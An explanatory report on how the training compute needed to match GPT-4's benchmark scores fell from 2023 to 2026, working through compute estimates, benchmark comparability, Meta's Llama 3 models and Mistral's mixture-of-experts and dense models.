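# How much training compute it takes to match GPT-4, from 2023 to 2026

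## What GPT-4 scored and what it took to train

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. It answered 86.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. Training it took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 (2.1e25) arithmetic operations. The compute requirement for a score is the smallest amount of training computation with which any model so far has reached it. As far as anyone outside the industry knows, the requirement for GPT-4's scores in March 2023 was the amount OpenAI had used to train it. Other developers have since reached many of those scores with much less computation, so the requirement has fallen steeply, though how far depends on which score one picks and how one measures it.

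The compute requirement matters because it limits who can build a system of a given ability. Training runs on GPT-4's scale stayed rare for years. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of AI models and the resources used to build them, had identified only 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 1e25 operations, about half of GPT-4's total.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

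A language model is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model further using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, attributes the model's abilities mainly to pre-training. RLHF did not improve its exam results, and lowered them unless the developers worked to prevent this.

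Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters private and sold access to the model through its own service.

Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter involved. Working out how to correct those parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the 6ND rule:

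training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 7e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e22 FLOP, 1/250 of the estimate for GPT-4. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count towards N. Halving N and doubling D leaves the total unchanged, so developers can use the same amount of compute in quite different ways. A good part of the later savings came from using compute better.

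OpenAI had reason to think that more compute makes a model more capable. It predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by extrapolating from models trained the same way with 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on some of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, using models trained with 1,000 times less. These predictions assume that the training method stays the same, whereas a better method reaches the same score with less compute.

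### Where the estimate for GPT-4 comes from

OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. It withheld that figure, the model's size and the hardware from *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023). Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP.

Epoch estimates training compute in several ways. If a developer has published parameter and token counts, Epoch calculates compute from their product. This gives 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and Epoch labels the figure "high-precision". If a developer has published very little, Epoch infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the inferred values were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and the length of the run.

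The hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the seconds they ran and the fraction of top speed they reached in practice. In a made-up example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 3e14 operations a second, running for 100 days at 35% of that speed, perform about 9.1e24 operations. Manufacturers publish the top speed, but outsiders have to find out or guess the other factors, and errors compound. Epoch marks its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and gives no range.

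An announcement by Inflection, a rival company, allows a rough check of Epoch's estimate. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. On Epoch's estimate that would be 8.4e24 FLOP, which is less than the 1e25 Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor, so Epoch raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 to 1e25. If 1e25 is 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 would have used 2.5e25. That is close to Epoch's estimate, but Inflection was presumably estimating too, so the agreement is weak evidence. GPT-4's total size is also not enough to calculate its training compute. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, but the 6ND rule needs the active parameters and the token count, and OpenAI has released neither.

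This uncertainty matters less when the saving is larger. If GPT-4's true training compute was between half and double Epoch's estimate, a model that matched it with a third of the estimated compute used between a sixth and two thirds of the true amount. A model that matched it with 1/250 of the estimate used less than a hundredth of the true amount across that whole range.

Training compute also covers only the run that produced the model and excludes the experiments that came before it. When a developer trains a small model on text that a stronger model generated, the small model's training compute excludes the compute used for the stronger model.

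### What GPT-4 scored

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Achiam and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt before each question. In HumanEval, a model writes short Python functions, and each one is run against a set of tests. GPT-4 scored 67.0% with no examples in the prompt. Both scores are for the base model, before post-training.

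The technical report's table of academic benchmarks has no score for MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) quotes 52.9% for the original GPT-4.

GPQA was released in November 2023, after GPT-4. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that the answers would be hard to find by web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset keeps 198 of the hardest questions, those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Guessing yields 25%. For GPT-4, that paper gives 39% and Chan gives 35.7%. With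 only 198 questions, the standard error on such scores is about 3.4 percentage points, so the two figures are hardly distinguishable. Both are only about 11 to 14 points above chance, which is a low score for later models to match.

Two measures combine results from several benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fits each model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score statistically to its results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8. The ECI has no natural zero or maximum, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis averages benchmark results to produce its Intelligence Index. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the version used in late 2025, which averaged ten benchmarks.

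OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after its release. The table compares the original with GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, whose scores come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results.

| Measure | What it asks | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Source for the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 86.7% | Achiam and colleagues |
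| HumanEval | Short Python functions that must pass tests | 67.0% | 88.2% | Achiam and colleagues |
| MATH | Competition problems in school mathematics | 52.9% | 73.4% | Chan |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions, four options each | 35.7% or 39% | 49.3% | Chan; *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| ECI | Fitted to results on several benchmarks | 125.8 | – | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, late-2025 version | Average of ten benchmarks | 21.5 | – | Artificial Analysis |

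### What counts as a match

The two versions of GPT-4 are level on MMLU but 21 points apart on HumanEval. On HumanEval, the compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore depends heavily on which version is meant. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in its family, scored 72.6%, which beats the original GPT-4. By Epoch's count, its training took 7.2e23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the original GPT-4's compute. The GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023 scored 83.7%, ahead of both the 8B model and the 70B model, which scored 80.5%. Within the Llama 3.1 family, only the 405B model scored higher, at 89.0%, and its training took 1.8 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

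Chan describes the same problem in company announcements. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it reported accurate numbers but compared the model with GPT-4's year-old scores from March 2023. Opus scored higher on every benchmark in that comparison. Against the GPT-4 Turbo versions then on sale, it scored lower on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

Prompting makes nearly as much difference. A tester can include solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) or leave them out (zero-shot), and can ask for just the answer or for written reasoning first (chain of thought). Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with five examples, below GPT-4's 86.4%, but 90.0% with a more elaborate procedure that used chains of thought. Small changes in wording can matter too. The Decoder's *GPT-4 crushes other LLMs according to new benchmark suite* reports that slightly altering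 the prompt cut the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, a question-answering test, from 74.0 to 55.5.

To get comparable scores, Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models on MMLU with the same five examples per subject and, where the models' interfaces allowed, the same prompt. Llama 3 70B scored 79.3%, almost exactly what Meta had reported. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below its published 86.4%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 6.9 points to 3.1. Part of GPT-4's drop may be due to a difference in model version, because Mai and Liang tested the June 2023 version that customers used, whereas the published score is for the base model. Llama 3 70B trails GPT-4 in both comparisons, but a model a few points stronger would have matched GPT-4 on HELM while still falling short of its published score.

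Testers have also changed how they prompt models. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, they still mixed few-shot and zero-shot prompts in the summer of 2024 but had all switched to zero-shot by early 2025. Comparing a new model's published MMLU score with GPT-4's therefore often means comparing a zero-shot result with written-out reasoning to a five-shot result without it. Chan found that chain of thought alone raised the MMLU score of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by 1.5 points, from 87.2% to 88.7%.

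Scores on composite indices are also hard to compare over time, because the makers change the tests. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. A year later the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis's September 2026 page for that model. The later score is lower because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests. GPT-4's score of 21.5 can be compared only with scores from the same version.

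For these reasons, this report uses the original GPT-4 of March 2023 as its fixed reference point. A model reaches GPT-4 level on a named benchmark or index when it scores at least as high as GPT-4. Results from testing both models with the same prompt take precedence over a comparison of published scores. A lead of two or three points on HumanEval or GPQA Diamond counts as a tie, because each has fewer than 200 items. Matching GPT-4 on one test is weak evidence that a model would match it on another, especially since developers can train towards a particular benchmark. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval but scored 68.4% on MMLU, 18 points below GPT-4.

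### Compute, training cost and price per answer

People often say that GPT-4's abilities have become so many times "cheaper" without saying what they mean. Three different quantities are in play.

Training compute is the number of operations in a training run, and training cost is that number multiplied by the cost of each operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Over three years at that rate, the chip cost of an identical training run falls to under a third. A company could therefore repeat OpenAI's run with the same methods and the same amount of compute, but pay far less for the chips. The falling cost per operation also explains why the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year while their compute has grown by a factor of 5.

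Training cost and compute are related closely enough that one can be used to estimate the other when information is limited. Epoch estimated the compute of Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, from its known training cost and the rate a cloud provider charged for chips. But a modest-sounding cost can be misleading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", yet Epoch estimates its compute at 3.6e25 FLOP, well above GPT-4's.

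The price a user pays for an answer from the finished model depends mainly on how many parameters each token passes through, how many tokens the answer takes and what margin the seller adds, so it can fall while training compute rises. At launch OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4's output. Erdil gives $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the GPT-4o of November 2024, which he puts at around 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's. Epoch's estimates of training compute for the three models rise from 2.1e25 to 2.2e25 and then 3.8e25 FLOP. The last two are rough, but they give no reason to think that the sixfold price cut came from a sixfold cut in training compute. OpenAI seems to have trained a smaller model for longer, probably with help from a larger one.

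Price is an even less reliable guide to training compute for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model produces ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, the answer costs eleven times what its length suggests. A small reasoning model may match GPT-4 with very little training compute because it uses more compute to answer each question.

### The frontier in late 2026

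GPT-4's level is now far below that of the best available models. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out that month, an ECI score of 167, or 41 points more than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, 41 points is about three years of progress.

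The older tests no longer measure most of that gap. By mid-2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its highest setting, had scored 93.3% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for the original GPT-4, and 83.4% on GPQA, compared with less than 40%. In July 2025 OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table of these benchmarks. Frontier training compute has also grown. The largest run on Epoch's mid-2025 list, for xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4.

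## Llama 3: smaller models trained on more text

In 2023 the best open-weight models were well short of GPT-4. Meta released Llama 2 that July, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It did better than most other open models, but *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) puts it about level with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. In results Meta published later, Llama 2 70B scored 69.7% on MMLU as a base model, 17 points less than GPT-4. After post-training it solved 25.6% of the HumanEval problems and 11.6% of the MATH problems, while the original GPT-4 solved 67.0% and 52.9%.

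Llama 2 70B had also taken far less compute to train. Its 1.8 trillion training tokens imply 7.6e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 1/28 of the estimate for GPT-4. Meta closed most of the gap in 2024 with three releases. Llama 3 came out in April in 8B and 70B sizes, Llama 3.1 added a 405B model in July, and Llama 3.3 followed in December with only a 70B model.

### What each model took to train

Meta published parameter and token counts for all of these models, so the 6ND rule applies directly. A model card is the technical summary that a developer posts alongside a model's files. Meta's card for the April models gives "over 15 trillion" tokens, so the 70B model took about

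6 × 70e9 × 15e12 = 6.3e24 FLOP.

For the 405B model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3.1 family, gives 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP.

Meta's own model card for *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (December 2024) also gives a total of over 15 trillion training tokens, which again works out to 6.3e24 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's |
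|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 26 | 7.6e23 | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2e23 | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3e24 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8e25 | 180% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3e24 | 30% |

The estimate of 6.3e24 FLOP is plausible given Meta's hardware figures. Meta's April model card reports 6.4 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 70B model. In its launch post, Meta (2024) reported that its most efficient set-up ran at just over 4e14 operations a second per chip. At that speed, 6.4 million hours would yield 9.2e24 FLOP, but chips seldom run at their best speed for a whole project. Even 9.2e24 FLOP is less than half of GPT-4's compute.

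### The 405B model used more compute than GPT-4

Llama 3.1 405B was among the first open-weight models to match GPT-4 across a broad range of tasks. Meta compared it with a GPT-4 version from January 2024, which was stronger than the original. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405B model scores higher on 14 of 16 tests, ties on one and scores lower only on finding facts hidden in a long text. Meta also had people compare the two models' answers to prompts from a set of about 7,000. Most differences were within the margin of error. The 405B model did better in longer conversations about reasoning and code, and GPT-4 did better in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese.

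Yet this match took 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute. If the estimate for GPT-4 is off by up to a factor of two, the true ratio could be from 0.9 to 3.6, so even at the low end the two runs used about the same amount of compute.

The base models' scores give no sign that Meta got more out of each operation in pre-training than OpenAI had. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares the 405B base model with GPT-4's published scores on six tests, and the Llama model scored lower on five. It scored 85.2% on MMLU (GPT-4: 86.4%), 61.0% on HumanEval (67.0%) and 89.0% on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K (92.0%), though the HumanEval gap is within the margin of error. It scored higher only on DROP, a reading test, by 84.8 to 80.9.

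But Meta was competing with the best models of mid-2024, not trying to match the GPT-4 of March 2023 with as little compute as possible. It kept scaling up afterwards, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of training compute for the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was 5.2e25 FLOP. Only the smaller models show how far the compute requirement had fallen.

### The 70B models came close with a third of the compute

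The Llama scores in the table are for the post-trained models. The December scores and the later GPQA scores come from the Llama 3.3 model card, for which Meta tested the July and December models the same way.

| Test | Original GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B, April | Llama 3.1 70B, July | Llama 3.3 70B, December | Llama 3.1 405B, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 86.4% | 82.0% | 83.6% | – | 87.3% |
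| MMLU, no examples, written reasoning | – | – | 86.0% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| MATH | 52.9% | 50.4% | 68.0% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | 39.5% (subset not stated) | 48.0% | 50.5% | 49.0% |

In April the 70B model clearly beat the original GPT-4 only on HumanEval. It roughly tied on GPQA and fell short on MATH and MMLU. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a commentary on the release, ranked it with the middle tier of closed models. Meta seems to have chosen the same tier for comparison, since its chart of human preferences compared the model with Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5. By July the 70B model was well ahead of the original GPT-4 on HumanEval, GPQA and MATH. It still trailed by 2.8 points on MMLU when both were given the same number of examples, and it remained slightly behind even when allowed to write out its reasoning.

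This comparison favours Llama, because GPT-4's MMLU and HumanEval scores are for its base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than GPT-4 on all six tests for which Meta gives scores for both models. It scored 79.3% on MMLU and 58.5% on HumanEval.

A comparison of two post-trained models is fairer. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 10 of 16 tests, including MATH (68.0% vs. 64.5%) and GPQA (46.7% vs. 41.4%). It scored lower on HumanEval (80.5% vs. 86.6%) and slightly lower on five-example MMLU. That version of GPT-4 is a GPT-4 Turbo model, which Epoch estimates took close to the same training compute as the original GPT-4. These results suggest that Llama 3.1 70B roughly matched a somewhat better model than the original GPT-4 with about 30% of the compute.

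Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. Meta looked for overlapping runs of eight tokens between its training data and each test. It classed 1% of MATH as contaminated and found no benefit to the 70B model's score. For MMLU and HumanEval, the method flagged so much text that Meta could not estimate the effect. The MATH result is therefore more reliable. The July and December models' lead over GPT-4 is also largest on MATH relative to chance variation, because MATH has many more problems than HumanEval.

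Composite measures give the same result. In December 2024, Erdil used the Artificial Analysis index to rate Llama 3.3 70B above the original GPT-4 overall. Epoch inferred the 70B model's training compute from its benchmark scores and got 2.0e25 FLOP, which is three times the true amount and almost the same as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

OpenAI never published how it trained GPT-4, so it is harder to establish how Meta achieved the saving. Llama 3 is easier to compare with Llama 2. Meta kept almost the same design and attributes the improvement to better, more varied data and more training. It removed duplicates, used Llama 2 to label examples of good text for its quality filters, and included four times as much code. It also changed how it splits text into tokens, so the average token covers 3.94 characters of English instead of 3.17. The model therefore processes about a quarter more text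 for the same number of operations.

### The compute-optimal ratio, and why Meta ignored it

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The researchers reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, so a developer who doubles one should also double the other. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points higher.

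Chinchilla saw 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and developers adopted that ratio as a rule of thumb. Putting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C / 120),

where C is the training compute. For the 6.3e24 FLOP that Meta spent on the 70B model, the rule recommends about 230 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and the training method. Meta repeated the exercise with its own data, in runs of up to 1e22 FLOP, and extrapolated to its budget of 3.8e25 FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per parameter, which is why the large model has 405 billion parameters. Scaling Meta's curve down to the 70B model's budget gives roughly 160 billion parameters and 6.4 trillion tokens. By either calculation, the model with the lowest training error for that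 budget would have been two to three times as large as the 70B model.

Meta deliberately exceeded the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio minimises only the training error for a given amount of training compute, and doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. Once users have put 45 trillion tokens through the 70B model, three times as many as it was trained on, they have used as much compute as its training did. A 160-billion-parameter model would take 2.3 times as much compute per token to run.

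Erdil thinks developers began choosing model sizes differently after GPT-4. Until March 2023, they chose sizes that would reach a given ability with as little training compute as possible. Then demand for AI products rose sharply, running the models became a large part of developers' costs, and it made sense to train smaller models for longer. Erdil's example is Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but used eight times the training compute.

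Llama 3's 8B and 70B models were both still improving at 15 trillion tokens of training text, though Meta puts the Chinchilla-optimal amount for an 8B model at about 200 billion. Each doubling of the text took twice the compute and improved the models by roughly the same amount. Meta acknowledges in the launch post that a larger model can match these smaller ones with less training compute.

Meta's own models illustrate the drawback of training a smaller model on more text. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took nearly the same compute, 7.2e23 and 7.6e23 FLOP, but the 8B model has a ninth of the parameters and was trained on eight times as much text. As base models, Llama 2 70B scored higher on 10 of the 11 tests in the April model card, even though Meta had improved its training data in the meantime. None of the 11 is a dedicated coding or mathematics test, where the new data should have helped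 most. After post-training, the 8B model scored higher on all five tests the card reports for post-trained models, including HumanEval, where it scored 62.2% against 25.6%.

Meta therefore probably needed less than 6.3e24 FLOP to reach the 70B model's scores. With the same data, a model of 160 to 230 billion parameters could presumably have reached them with less training compute, but it would have cost more to run.

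### Better scores from the same pre-training

Between April and December 2024, the 70B model improved a lot while its pre-training stayed almost the same. On seven of the nine tests reported for both the April and July base models, the scores differ by less than half a point. In July, Meta added a stage of training on long documents. This stage used about 800 billion tokens for the 405B model, and a similar stage for the 70B model would have added about 5% to its compute.

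The July and December models probably share one pre-trained base. Both model cards list over 15 trillion training tokens and a data cutoff of December 2023. The versions of the cards in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* and *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, also list the same cumulative 39.3 million chip-hours. Yet the December model scored higher than the July model on MATH (77.0%, up from 68.0%) and HumanEval (88.4%, up from 80.5%). It also scored higher on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing more than 400 words (92.1%, up from 87.5%). The score on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, stayed at 86.0%. The unchanged MMLU score fits Meta's stated view that post-training should teach a model to recognise what it knows, and not try to add facts.

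In April, Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers, including over 10 million annotated by people, and then trained it on rankings of better and worse answers. Meta credits the rankings with much of the gain in reasoning and coding. On a hard question, the model sometimes produced a correct line of reasoning among several wrong ones, and training on the rankings taught it to favour the correct one.

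For Llama 3.1, Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared answers from different models, and Meta used their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers automatically. Meta then typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the language model on the kept answers. Finally, Meta trained the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

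Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller models during post-training, and reports that the 8B and 70B models became significantly better at coding when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405B model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse, so Meta had to add outside feedback by running the generated programs against tests and keeping only the dialogues that ended in a working solution. The 405B model was still in training in April, so the first 70B model reached its scores without help from the finished version.

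Meta disclosed less about the December release. The model card names the same broad methods, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but lists over 25 million synthetic examples where the April card listed human-annotated ones. It does not name the model that wrote them, which was most likely the 405B model. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from a stronger teacher model and how much from better training methods.

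Fine-tuning itself adds almost nothing to the compute. If the 25 million examples were as long as Meta's July average of about 850 tokens, one pass through them would take 9e21 FLOP, or 0.14% of the pre-training total. But if the 405B model wrote those examples, the 6.3e24 FLOP total leaves out the compute used to train that model, which was six times as much as for the 70B model. A developer limited to 6.3e24 FLOP could in principle have trained the April model on its own, but would probably have needed access to someone else's larger model to produce the December one.

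## Mistral and DeepSeek: models that use part of their weights for each token

Llama 3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its parameters for every token. A developer can reduce the compute per token by making a dense model smaller, as Meta did, or by building a large model and using only part of it for each token. Mistral took the second approach with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model released in December 2023 that roughly matched GPT-3.5 but fell well short of GPT-4. A year later, DeepSeek took the same idea much further with DeepSeek-V3, which beat the original GPT-4 on MMLU, MATH and GPQA with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

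### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small component, the router, that picks a few experts for each token. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) traces the idea to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991.

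Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe Mistral's version. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts in each. A token arrives at a layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, x. The router multiplies this list by a table of trained weights to get eight scores, one per expert. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into shares that add up to one. If those scores are 2.0 and 1.0, for example, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The two experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions:

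output = 0.73 × E₁(x) + 0.27 × E₂(x)

The layer doesn't use the other six experts for this token. The next layer has its own router, which selects from its own set of eight experts.

Using only some of the weights for each token reduces training compute as well as the compute needed to run the model. An expert that doesn't process a token doesn't affect the prediction, so training on that token doesn't adjust the expert's parameters. All six operations in the 6ND rule therefore apply only to active parameters.

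The totals can be calculated from the layer sizes that Jiang and colleagues published. Each expert has about 176 million parameters, so one expert in each of the 32 layers adds up to 5.64 billion. Attention and the other parts that every token uses add about 1.6 billion.

total parameters = 8 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 47 billion

active parameters = 2 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 13 billion

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters its name suggests, because the experts share the rest of the model. Adding experts would increase the total parameter count but barely change the compute per token. It would also take more memory, because the model may use any expert for any token and so has to be fully loaded.

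Jiang and colleagues found that the router assigned tokens to experts more by the form of the text than by its subject. The router distributed tokens from scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts in nearly the same way. It always sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts in the first and last layers.

### Mixtral matched GPT-3.5, not GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B, then one of the best open-weight models, and with GPT-3.5. MT-Bench, in the last row, is a set of conversations that a language model grades out of ten.

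| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 49.8% | 52.2% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 53.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | 6.86 | 8.32 | 8.30 |

GPT-4 scored much higher than Mixtral on the standard tests, with 86.4% to 70.6% on MMLU and 67.0% to 40.2% on HumanEval. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 52.9%, while Mixtral scored 28.4% even when the most common of its four answers was counted.

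The gap looked smaller in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. In late December 2023, Mixtral had a rating of 1121 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1192. On the site's Elo scale, a 71-point difference means people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. Both models can handle many everyday requests, so these votes are a weaker test than MMLU or MATH of whether a model matches GPT-4.

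Mixtral uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token as Llama 2 70B, so it takes far less compute to run. Its saving in training compute is uncertain because Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) lists 8 trillion training tokens for the earlier Mistral 7B, a figure that did not come from Mistral, and 2 trillion for Llama 2. By the 6ND rule, training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4e23 FLOP. If Mixtral was trained on 8 trillion tokens, it took 6.2e23 FLOP, about a quarter less than Llama 2 70B. If it was trained on 2 trillion, it took 1.6e23 FLOP, about four fifths less.

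### What the missing token counts leave uncertain

Mistral has usually disclosed the size of its models but rarely how much text they were trained on. For each model, the table shows how much compute it would take to train on a trillion tokens, and how many tokens it would take to match the estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per trillion tokens | Tokens needed to equal GPT-4's compute |
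|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 7.8e22 | 269 trillion |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 2.3e23 | 90 trillion |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 7.4e23 | 28 trillion |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24 billion | 24 billion | 1.4e23 | 146 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 2.5e23 | 85 trillion |

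Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and nothing suggests that Mistral used six times as many for Mixtral 8x22B. That model almost certainly took much less compute than GPT-4. But it also scored lower, at about 78% on MMLU, so it does not show that the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen.

Mistral Large 2, by contrast, scores close to GPT-4 but may also have used close to as much compute. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* lists equal total and active parameter counts, which confirms that the model is dense. Mistral reported a score of 84.0% on MMLU, and Willison's *Mistral Large 2* quotes the company's claim that the model performed on par with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* gives it an ECI score of 128, with a 90% confidence interval of 122 to 131. That interval includes GPT-4's 125.8, so the two are level on this measure.

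Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about as much training compute as GPT-4. By the 6ND rule, that would mean about 28 trillion training tokens, nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.1e25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's. Mistral has published nothing that shows which figure is right, so Mistral Large 2 can't be used as evidence that matching GPT-4 takes less compute.

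Mistral Small 3 is more informative. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, gave its training data as 8 trillion tokens when the company launched it, which yields

6 × 24e9 × 8e12 = 1.15e24 FLOP,

or 1/18 of the estimate for GPT-4. Even with 15 trillion tokens, the total would be only 2.2e24, about a tenth.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* describes the model as on par with Llama 3.3 70B and reports an MMLU score of just over 81%, 5 points below GPT-4's. On HumanEval and MATH, Mistral reported about 85% and 71%, well above the original GPT-4's scores. The 70B Llama models showed the same pattern, but Mistral Small 3 took less than a fifth of their training compute.

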